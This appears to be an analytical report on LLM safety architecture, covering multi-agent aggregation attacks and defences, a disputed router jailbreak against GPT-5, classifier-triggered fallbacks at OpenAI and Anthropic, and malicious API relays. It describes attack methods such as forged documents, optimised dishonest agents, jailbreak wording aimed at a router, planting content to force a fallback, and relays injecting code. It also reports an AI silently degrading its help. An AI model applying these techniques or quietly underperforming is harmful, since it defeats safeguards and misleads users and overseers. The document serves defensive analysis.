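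Wang and Mannby ran a more realistic test on two commercial coding assistants. They planted forged documents in a folder and had a strong model delegate the search to a cheaper one. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted the wrong answer on 1 of 180 questions when it read the folder itself. Haiku 4.5, the cheaper model, accepted it on 136 when working alone, and Opus accepted it on 75 when Haiku did the reading. Opus made no errors when another copy of Opus did the reading, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

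In Wang and Mannby's results, Opus with Haiku failed only about half as often as Haiku alone. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that the weakest agent determines the safety of the system. The strong model also has to be able to spot the forgery. When the forgery was a simple notice of correction, GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex accepted it 172 times out of 180, with no weaker model involved.

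Part of the problem is that summaries can omit warning signs. The forged documents lacked a reference line that every genuine one had. Opus mentioned the missing line in all 180 trials when it read the documents directly, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. Opus still accepted the wrong answer in 21 of those 96. The way a report was delivered also had an effect. In another test, models accepted the same false report in 85% of cases when it arrived as the result of a tool they had called, and in 46% when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

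Inexpensive changes reduced failures in a small test. Without a defence, the system in the coding assistant failed on 15 of 40 questions. It failed on 3 when the cheaper model had to quote the original record. In a separate trial without that requirement, it failed on 1 when a sceptical checker was told only that the folder might be unreliable. The strong model made no errors when it had to read the record itself, but this gives up some of the saving from delegation.

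### Aggregation that tolerates a few dishonest members

An aggregator with no source to check can still compare the members with one another. Wolf and colleagues tried four defences in their worst case. Three convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sort the texts into two groups by similarity.

| Defence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which texts belong together | 55% |
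| Run the final model on different combinations of texts and take a vote | 61% |
| Run it on different combinations, discard the smaller group of answers, and run it again on the rest | 80% |
| Discard the smaller group of texts before the final model reads them | 82% |
| No dishonest member | 92% |

The vote over combinations may have done poorly because the dishonest model's text appears in four of the seven combinations that three texts can form. Discarding the odd text out worked best and took much less computation. On the open-ended questions, both methods that discard a group restored the full benefit of the mixture-of-agents. However, the dishonest model followed fixed instructions and did not try to evade the defences.

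Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested a more determined attacker. In their systems, a manager divides a task into parts and gives each part to a group of ten agents. The attacker controls two agents in one of the groups. To prepare those agents' replies, the attacker uses one language model to write candidates, tries them on a copy of the system, and uses another model to explain what went wrong. After 15 rounds of revision, the attacker sends the best version.

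The attack worked against managers that summarise the replies, pick the reply with the highest confidence score, or use other models as judges. An attacker who knew the honest replies, the aggregation rule and the manager's model succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. Without any of that knowledge, the attacker still made a summarising manager give a wrong answer to 61% of tasks about news, and a specific wrong answer to 49%. Under a plain majority vote, two dishonest members out of ten could not outvote eight that agreed.

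Wang and colleagues propose a rule called SecMAS that brings some of this protection to free text. The rule compares every pair of replies. In a group of m agents, of which at most f are dishonest, each reply's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 replies most like it, and the manager uses the reply with the highest score. With ten agents, two of them dishonest, each score counts six other replies. The two dishonest agents can raise each other's scores by sending nearly identical texts, but the other five replies counted in each of their scores come from honest agents, so their texts must resemble those too to score well. In the tests, the rule reduced the success of every attack to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and optimised against it.

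Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is weak at this group size. Similarity is 1 for texts with the same meaning. If every honest reply has a similarity of at least 0.98 to the correct answer, the theorem guarantees that the reply SecMAS selects has a similarity of at least about 0.80. If the honest replies reach only 0.90, the guaranteed value falls below zero and is uninformative. The case for SecMAS therefore depends on the experiments, in which the rule was set for two dishonest agents and there were exactly two.

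Other defences try to identify the dishonest members. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) excludes members it identifies as malicious from the final vote. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) scores each member's contribution and looks for scores that deviate from the majority. It identified the malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases, even when those agents knew how the scoring worked. It also flagged honest members that had passed on false claims, which may be useful because they do the same harm as dishonest ones.

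A system can also treat disagreement as a warning. In *The Value of Variance* (2026), one model in a debate deliberately introduced subtle errors. The debate's wrong answers still involved much more uncertainty, both within and between the models, than its right ones, so an operator could send the uncertain cases to a person.

Most of these methods treat the majority as honest and correct. This is reasonable if the attacker controls one or two members, but much less reasonable if the attack is in the input. In the contract example, every member would read the supplier's file. If the hidden sentence fools seven of ten, their replies will be similar and SecMAS will probably choose one of them. The members would disagree little, and a defence that looks for outliers might discard the three that were not fooled.

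## A disputed report about GPT-5's router

In a well-publicised report, *PROMISQROUTE*, Adversa AI claimed on 19 August 2025 that a few ordinary words could make GPT-5's router in ChatGPT send a harmful request to a less protected model. Adversa sells AI security, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI had said that the router takes account of what users ask for. But the report lacks a record of which model answered each request, which researchers can keep when they attack open-source routers. An ordinary jailbreak unrelated to routing could therefore have produced the same results.

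### What OpenAI said at launch

OpenAI described the system in *Introducing GPT‑5* on 7 August 2025. An efficient model answered most questions, a model called GPT-5 thinking reasoned at length about harder ones, and a router chose between them. The router considered the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to think hard. Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model took over. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model "in the near future".

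According to OpenAI, the wording of a request could send it to the reasoning model. OpenAI did not say whether asking for a quick answer could steer a request away from that model, though a router that responds to one kind of instruction might well respond to the other.

OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. A phrase that worked on the router one week could therefore stop working the next.

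There was also some reason to expect the two models to differ in safety. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and added extra biology safeguards, including always-on filters and monitors that checked its reasoning. The launch announcement describes these safeguards only for GPT-5 thinking, but that doesn't establish that the fast model lacked them or was easier to jailbreak.

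### What Adversa demonstrated

Adversa compares the attack to server-side request forgery, in which a web server fetches any address a user supplies and so lets outsiders reach internal systems. In Adversa's view, the router trusts the user's message in the same way and gives the user access to weaker models. The comparison makes the problem sound worse than it was, because ChatGPT users could soon pick a fast model from a menu that OpenAI added in August 2025 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

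Adversa first tried jailbreaks on GPT-5's default setting. A familiar jailbreak worked with no wording aimed at the router, and so did an easier question. A request that named an older model, GPT-4o, also worked, though Adversa concedes that GPT-4o may not have written the answer. When Adversa asked for GPT-5 thinking instead, it got a refusal, so it suspected that a smaller GPT-5 model had answered the request naming GPT-4o.

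Jailbreaks were succeeding without the added wording, so these results could not show that it mattered. Adversa therefore looked for a jailbreak that failed, and found a long, complex one that GPT-5 refused on its default setting. The same jailbreak succeeded when Adversa put a short request for speed in front of it. The answer came almost at once, which Adversa took as proof that a much smaller model had written it. A cruder version that piled up words about speed also worked. When Adversa manually selected GPT-5 thinking, the model spent almost a minute on the request and refused.

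The best evidence is that GPT-5 refused the prompt without the added words and answered it with them. Adversa doesn't report how many times it tried each version, or make clear whether the prompt that GPT-5 thinking refused included the added words. If it did, those words alone were not enough to get that model to answer, which would support the rerouting explanation. Otherwise, the refusal isn't evidence of what effect the words had.

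Adversa gives less evidence for some of its broader claims. It says it reverse-engineered the router, but later calls its account of how the router works an assumption. It lists attacks that use false technical labels, such as a fake instruction to override the choice of model, but gives no results for them. It names GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano as possible destinations, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* adds GPT-3.5. OpenAI's description of the router includes no older models. If the added words did change the route, a switch from GPT-5 thinking to the fast GPT-5 model is more likely than a switch to GPT-4.

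Adversa also estimates that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year. It warns readers not to take its calculations as ground truth, and the warning is justified. Adversa assumed a billion requests a day, guessed how the router divides them, and used partly estimated token prices instead of OpenAI's actual costs. It also made an arithmetic error. It puts the daily cost with routing at $0.85 million to $1.2 million, but its own inputs give about $0.58 million, which would raise the annual saving to about $2.07 billion. Both savings figures compare routing with running GPT-5 at its highest effort on every request.

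### A different model or an ordinary jailbreak

The added words may have sent the request to another model, as Adversa believes. They may instead have caused the same model to answer, since a casual tone can itself work as a jailbreak. Or the same model may have answered after less reasoning. OpenAI noted at launch that GPT-5's reasoning effort could vary in ChatGPT, and a model that reasons for less time might be quicker and easier to jailbreak. Adversa's cost estimate treats GPT-5 at minimal, medium and high effort as separate destinations for the router, although these are settings of one model.

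The speed of the answer suggests that no long reasoning took place, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from a smaller model, the ordinary fast model, or a reasoning model on a low setting.

Chance is another possible explanation. Adversa began to suspect the router because GPT-5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered the same prompt, which Adversa thought too variable for a "deterministic" model. But chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so a single model can refuse a prompt and then answer it. Suppose a jailbreak works on one model 30% of the time and the added words have no effect. If someone tried it once without the words and then once with them, the first attempt would fail and the second succeed in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases. Someone who tried five ineffective wordings, once each, would see at least one succeed 83% of the time.

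Research teams from SPLX and NeuralTrust also jailbroke GPT-5 by other means within a day of its launch, according to the United Nations University article *AI Social Engineering*. Their methods included disguising requests and steering a story over several turns. The article also reports that GPT-4o scored 97% for safety when the testers gave it protective instructions, compared with 55% for GPT-5. If that result holds for Adversa's prompts, switching to GPT-4o would have made the jailbreak less likely to work.

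The Decoder reported that after the August change, users could hover over ChatGPT's Regenerate button to see a label naming the model that wrote the answer. This gave outsiders a partial view of the routing. Adversa's account doesn't mention the label, but Adversa began investigating on 8 August and may have finished testing before the label appeared.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the claim, and SecurityWeek's article includes no comment from the company. No independent team appears to have published a controlled replication, although at least one GitHub repository is described as containing a working version. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the claim, tested only other routers.

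### Why laboratory routers might behave differently

Differences in training could explain why Adversa's claim seems to conflict with the finding by Shafran and colleagues that telling a router in plain English to use the strong model mostly worked poorly. The open-source routers in that study learned from votes on answers, which did little to train them to follow a user's stated wish. OpenAI designed its router to consider the user's intent, and trained it partly on users' own switches between models. If people who wanted quick replies often switched to the fast model, the router could have learned to send similar requests there.

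The direction was different too. Adversa wanted a weaker model, while Shafran and colleagues asked for the stronger one and sometimes got the weaker.

A router that gives a quick reply to someone who asks for one is working as intended, and this causes harm only if the fast model is less well protected. Adversa's main remedy is to choose the model without using the user's message, but then the router couldn't tell easy requests from hard ones. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief executive, gave SecurityWeek more practical suggestions: putting a safety check in front of the router, making every model safe, or ideally both. Making every model safe would help whether the added words changed the route or simply worked as a jailbreak.

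### What happened to automatic routing

OpenAI has since removed most automatic routing by difficulty from ChatGPT. It had added a menu in August 2025 after complaints that the router was opaque and unreliable. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing separate routing for safety. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT might temporarily switch to a more suitable model for sensitive or emotional conversations, one message at a time. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

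On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was ending automatic switching to reasoning models for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Requests on these plans now went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless users chose otherwise. OpenAI explained that these users preferred the standard chat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

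According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after launch that the router had raised the use of the more expensive reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. That increase fits poorly with Adversa's view that the router existed to save money and that OpenAI therefore couldn't afford to remove it. After the change, a free user needed no special wording to reach the cheapest model, so that model's own safeguards mattered more. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests than its predecessor.

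Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for longer:

- On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In June 2026, its successor GPT-5.5 Instant could still pass complex tasks to a reasoning model.
- On 17 March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic option into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).
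- On 14 September 2026, OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, but kept switching for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

At the end of October 2026, Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT decide to think for longer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT could still switch users to another model when they reached a limit. For most paying users, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, now covered every level from instant answers to very long reasoning, and users picked the level themselves. Using a single model comes close to the plan OpenAI announced in August 2025.

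### The test that would decide it

A test of Adversa's claim would have to measure the route and the effect of the wording separately:

1. Take a set of harmful prompts and write three versions of each: one unchanged, one with the request for speed, and one with an unrelated sentence of similar length and tone.
2. Send every version to the routed product many times, in new conversations and random order, over a period short enough that the router doesn't change. For each answer, log which model wrote it and how much reasoning effort it used.
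3. Send the same versions directly to each model, with the same operator instructions and safety filters as in the product.
4. Have graders judge the answers without knowing which version or model produced them.

OpenAI is best placed to run this test. GPT-5 is no longer in ChatGPT, so testing the original claim would require the August 2025 router and models, or logs from that time. Outsiders also can't select every model in the current product. For example, OpenAI says the menu does not include the mini model it introduced on 6 July 2026 for users who had reached their limits.

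The table uses invented figures to show why the log and the direct tests are necessary. Each cell gives the rate without the added words, then the rate with them.

| | The words change the route | The words work as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the fast model answers | 20% → 90% | 20% → 20% |
| Harmful answers when sent directly to the fast model | 40% → 40% | 40% → 62.5% |
| Harmful answers when sent directly to the reasoning model | 5% → 5% | 5% → 30% |
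| **Harmful answers from the routed product** | **12% → 36.5%** | **12% → 36.5%** |

A user of the product would see the same rise of 24.5 percentage points in both cases. The part that comes from routing equals the change in the fast model's share multiplied by the gap between the two models' rates without the added words. In the first case this is 0.70 × 35 = 24.5 points, the full rise, and in the second it is zero. If the result is between zero and the full rise, the rest comes from the wording's effect on the models themselves. The calculation should be done prompt by prompt, because a router may send the fast model the prompts it handles worst.

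## Fallback to a less capable model as a safety measure

Operators use fallbacks for two purposes. An *outage fallback* keeps a product running when a model is down, over its rate limit or too expensive to keep using, so the best substitute is as good as the original. A *safety fallback* handles requests that a classifier flags as dangerous, so the operator wants a substitute that is less capable than the original, at least at the dangerous task.

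A safety fallback relies more on the second model's inability to complete a request than on its refusals. Anthropic's Fable 5 sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic separates fallback for safety from fallback for availability in its API, the interface through which developers' programs call its models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that only a classifier's decision triggers a switch to the fallback model, so the developer gets an error if the requested model is overloaded or over its rate limit. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal.

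### OpenAI's rerouting of suspected cyberattacks

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. It also ran monitors that sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page.

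The monitoring uses a fast classifier to pick out text about cybersecurity, then a reasoning model to sort that text by risk. The reasoning model flags harmful actions, such as stealing data, and "high-risk dual-use" work that defenders also do, such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that the monitors might affect legitimate security work. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. At launch, the monitoring checks applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases later.

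OpenAI expected to reroute a very small portion of traffic, but some users had no clear notice when it happened. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool announced the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user on the discussion site Hacker News noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, and turned on logging to find out why. The user posted a log from 12 February with GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. One log isn't enough to establish what caused the switch, and the user said they had already verified their identity.

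The safeguard only works if GPT-5.2 is less useful to an attacker than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of 11 simulated network attacks and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed 7. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that GPT-5.2 did at least as well on each of its three kinds of challenge. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and both models scored 53% on evading detection. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 with different supporting software, which could explain some of these results.

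With its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI let users decide whether to switch models. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. A flagged request in Codex waits for an additional check, and the user may be able to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model that skips this check. OpenAI says that Codex will not switch models silently through this control and that its other safeguards still apply.

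For API customers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access, but no fallback to a less capable model. If an application doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, one user's suspicious requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

### Anthropic's switches from Fable and Opus

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with some safeguards removed. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at *distillation* (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. It reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

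A fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, so the operator can set a classifier to flag more requests. Anthropic did this with biology, initially blocking almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The update Anthropic announced on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic considered less able to help a malicious user in that field.

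The table shows the arrangement in autumn 2026, according to the API documentation and two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Development of frontier LLMs | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
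| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Refused |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Refused |

"Less capable" here means less capable at the dangerous task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points on a general index of useful tasks, while Fable 5 with its fallbacks scored 60. Anthropic nevertheless lets Opus 5 answer biology questions that it does not let Fable 5 answer, because it judges Opus 5 weaker at long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries.

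In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

In the API, switching is off by default, so a developer who hasn't set up a fallback receives a refusal. A developer who has set one up can let Anthropic pick the substitute or name up to three models. In server-side fallback, where Anthropic makes the switch, the named models must be ones it permits as substitutes for the requested model. A developer who writes their own retry can send the refused request to any model.

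### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that limited its effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests to develop frontier LLMs, such as work on training infrastructure or chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card passage about this measure. Anthropic defended it as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

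Many researchers objected. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible switches for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and the hidden safeguard damaging. Anthropic changed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, according to a company statement reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

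Notifying users of a fallback weakens security, because attackers learn that the classifier caught them. They can reword the request and try again until no notice appears. Hiding the fallback denies them that signal, but honest users who get worse answers then have no way to know why.

Anthropic has since made some of this probing more expensive. In June, it did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September, it charged for such requests when its biology, frontier-LLM or reasoning-extraction classifier blocked them, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Requests blocked by the cybersecurity classifier before any output remained free, because Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives.

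### Which model the evaluators tested

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent evaluators struggled to tell how much of Fable 5's performance was its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 automatically took over flagged tasks, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Through the API, evaluators received refusals and had to either score them as failures or let Opus retry.

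Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. On the company's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points.

Fallback rates in these tests were often far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded a switch on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them. Anthropic's figure covers ordinary use, while tests contain many more hard science questions.

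On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed without a switch, 17.6% for tasks where Opus took part, and 22.0% for both groups combined. Those rates imply that Opus took part in about 15% of tasks, not 35%, so the published figures probably count tasks in different ways.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. The test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't measure what users of the apps could get from Opus after the switch. The test also included no attempts to evade the safeguards.

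Evaluators can now use software that records which model produced each answer. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains how this works and warns that a refusal usually scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. According to the manual, Anthropic's API doesn't report why the first model declined if a second one answers. Anthropic's current documentation says it does, so the manual may describe an earlier version of the API.

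### Attacks that the classifier misses

When a classifier misses an attack, the system doesn't fall back and the strongest model answers. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set that included borderline cases and past jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses. It may perform better in everyday use, but attackers look for hard cases.

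Outside testers also found ways past the monitor. In one campaign, they searched for 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that worked on all six of OpenAI's sample requests. In another, they spent 2,151 hours and found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak that used a single message and succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests within 200 attempts.

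OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find and because it also tracks suspicious behaviour on each account. It acknowledged that attackers could split a harmful project into steps that each look low-risk, so no single step would trigger a switch.

Fable 5's classifiers did better in Anthropic's tests, though not perfectly. A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

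A report from Amazon prompted the order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an improved classifier aimed at that technique.

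### What the fallback model receives

When a safety classifier sends flagged requests to a less capable model, a larger share of that model's requests are malicious than in the system as a whole. Suppose 0.1% of a million requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The fallback model then receives 900 malicious requests and 29,970 harmless ones, so about 2.9% of its requests are malicious.

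| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Sent to the fallback model | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% |
| Kept by the main model | 100 | 969,030 | 0.01% |

The fallback model handles about 3% of the traffic and 90% of the attacks. A request it receives is 29 times as likely to be malicious as a request in overall traffic, and about 280 times as likely as one that reaches the main model. An operator who judges the fallback model by its behavior on average traffic will therefore underestimate how much harmful help it gives.

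The factor of 29 is the share of attacks that the classifier catches divided by the share of all traffic that it flags (90% / 3.1%), so fewer false alarms raise it. If the operator cut false alarms by 85% and still caught 90% of attacks, about 17% of the requests sent to the fallback model would be malicious, or 167 times the base rate. A more precise classifier is better for users, but a larger share of the requests it sends to the fallback model is malicious.

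As with RerouteGuard, most of the flagged requests are harmless, here about 33 harmless requests for every attack. In OpenAI's hard test set, only 37.1% of the prompts that the monitor flagged were risky, and OpenAI warns that false positives can delay the detection of real attackers. Users whose harmless requests are flagged get worse answers. At launch, Anthropic knew that its broad biology classifier would frustrate legitimate biologists. Even after the August update, Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Both companies offer verified professionals access with fewer restrictions.

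A fallback gives attackers a second chance that a refusal does not. If the second model gave useful help with 20% of the 900 malicious requests it received, that would add 180 successes to any from the 100 requests that the classifier missed. This overstates the added harm when the same people can already use the second model. Anyone whom Fable 5 refused could take the request to Opus themselves, and Anthropic's apps suggest this to users who have turned off automatic switching. In that case, the fallback is more dangerous than a refusal mainly if the second model receives something that the attacker could not have given it directly.

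### Context, tools and permissions after a switch

The fallback model may receive text that the first model wrote. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the answer isn't streamed, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over. In both cases, the fallback model still receives earlier answers from the conversation. An attacker might therefore get a plan from the stronger model and have the weaker one complete it, much as Jones and colleagues split tasks between models. This is an inference from how the API works, not a documented attack.

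As in a switch between providers, the second model usually doesn't receive the first model's private reasoning, but it does receive its tools. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how a developer can change the fallback attempt's length limit, reasoning, output settings and speed, but the available changes don't include removing tools. Developers who write their own retry can remove tools, but they then lose Anthropic's partial refund of the switching cost, which requires identical instructions, messages and tools. The easiest and cheapest arrangement therefore gives the second model all of the first model's tools, even if the second is easier to hijack.

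Content that the user did not write can trigger a fallback, according to Anthropic's help pages, because its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. An attacker could perhaps exploit this, although no such attack appears in the companies' documentation. In the contract example, the supplier could include a passage that looks like dual-use biology, so that the assistant moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and then plant instructions tailored to Opus 5. This would help the attacker only if Opus 5 followed planted instructions more readily than Fable 5. An attacker who only wanted to degrade the service would not need the planted instructions. The switch could last for about an hour, because the API can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model.

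An attacker who used up a rate limit to force an outage fallback could also keep requests away from the main model's classifiers, though this too is inference. If the attacker instead used up the safety fallback's rate limit, flagged requests would be refused, which is safer but worse for legitimate users.

A fallback meant for outages can also undo a safety measure without any attack. If a gateway treats OpenAI's error for suspicious cyber activity like any other error, it could pass the request to another company's model, which may be just as capable and have no comparable classifier. Operators can prevent this with a separate fallback list for safety errors, which LiteLLM supports.

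### Refusals that client code mishandles

When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's API returns status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. Monitoring software that counts errors will therefore miss the refusal. The response may also contain no text, so a badly written program could treat it as an empty result. A hypothetical tool that searches code for security flaws, for instance, might record that it had found none, and security code is the kind of material most likely to trigger the cyber classifier. Anthropic advises developers to check the field that gives the reason the response stopped, and to log refusals and fallback answers as separate events.

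Other mistakes come from code that handles only the ordinary case. Developers must request the fallback on every call, because no setting turns it on for a whole account. Retry buttons, error handlers and background jobs often build their own requests and can leave it out. Some programs resend a refused request to the same model, which usually refuses again because the flagged content is still there. If the first model stops partway through a tool call, the program must discard the fragment, since it may be unreadable or incomplete.

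Records can also name the wrong model. Bricken and colleagues warn that usage statistics will be wrong if a program logs the model it requested instead of the one that answered. When a later turn goes straight to the fallback model, no model declines that turn, so the answer carries no marker of a switch, and the developer has to check the response's usage record to see which model answered. After a hijacking, an investigator who relied on the requested name could blame Fable 5 for something that Opus did.

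In Claude Code, only the subagent that gets a refusal switches to Opus, while the others stay on Fable 5. A developer who builds a similar multi-agent system must set up the fallback for each agent separately. After a fallback, the main agent may rely on a subagent's report without any sign that a weaker model wrote it. In Wang and Mannby's tests, a strong model often accepted a weaker one's mistaken reading of forged documents. A program that passes reports between agents should therefore include the name of the model that wrote each one.

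## Field measurements of gateways and relays

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the software between the customer and the models is trustworthy, but it may not be. In 2026, one study found that nine of 428 relays inserted malicious code into commands that an agent was about to run. Another study tested 20 relays in a different part of the market and found no such tampering, but nine gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's.

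### What a gateway can read and change

When an application connects directly to a provider, TLS hides the conversation from everyone in between. A customer who uses a gateway enters the gateway's address instead of the provider's, so the encrypted connection ends at the gateway. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway decrypts the request, attaches one of its own provider keys and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The gateway therefore holds the whole exchange as readable text, including prompts, files, tool results and any passwords they contain.

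A relay's operator can edit the answer, change a tool call or secretly substitute a cheaper model. The customer can't tell, because nothing in the response proves that it came unchanged from the provider. In the contract example, a dishonest operator could change the recipient of an email the assistant is about to send. This requires no jailbreak or prompt injection, and choosing a more robust model doesn't help, because the tampering happens after the model produces its output.

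A request may also pass through several relays. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller, the reseller buys from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses OpenRouter, which calls the company that runs the model. Each of them can read and change everything that passes through it, and the developer knows only the reseller.

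Several of these studies call the services "routers", although many simply forward each request to the model that the customer named.

### Injected code and stolen credentials

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid relays on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's summary of the full paper, they opened an account on each relay and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated test environment. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call the relay returned, while the researchers monitored for unexpected connections, file changes and processes.

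The researchers counted a relay as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package. They also exposed *canary* credentials, which are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, to the relays and checked whether anyone used them.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
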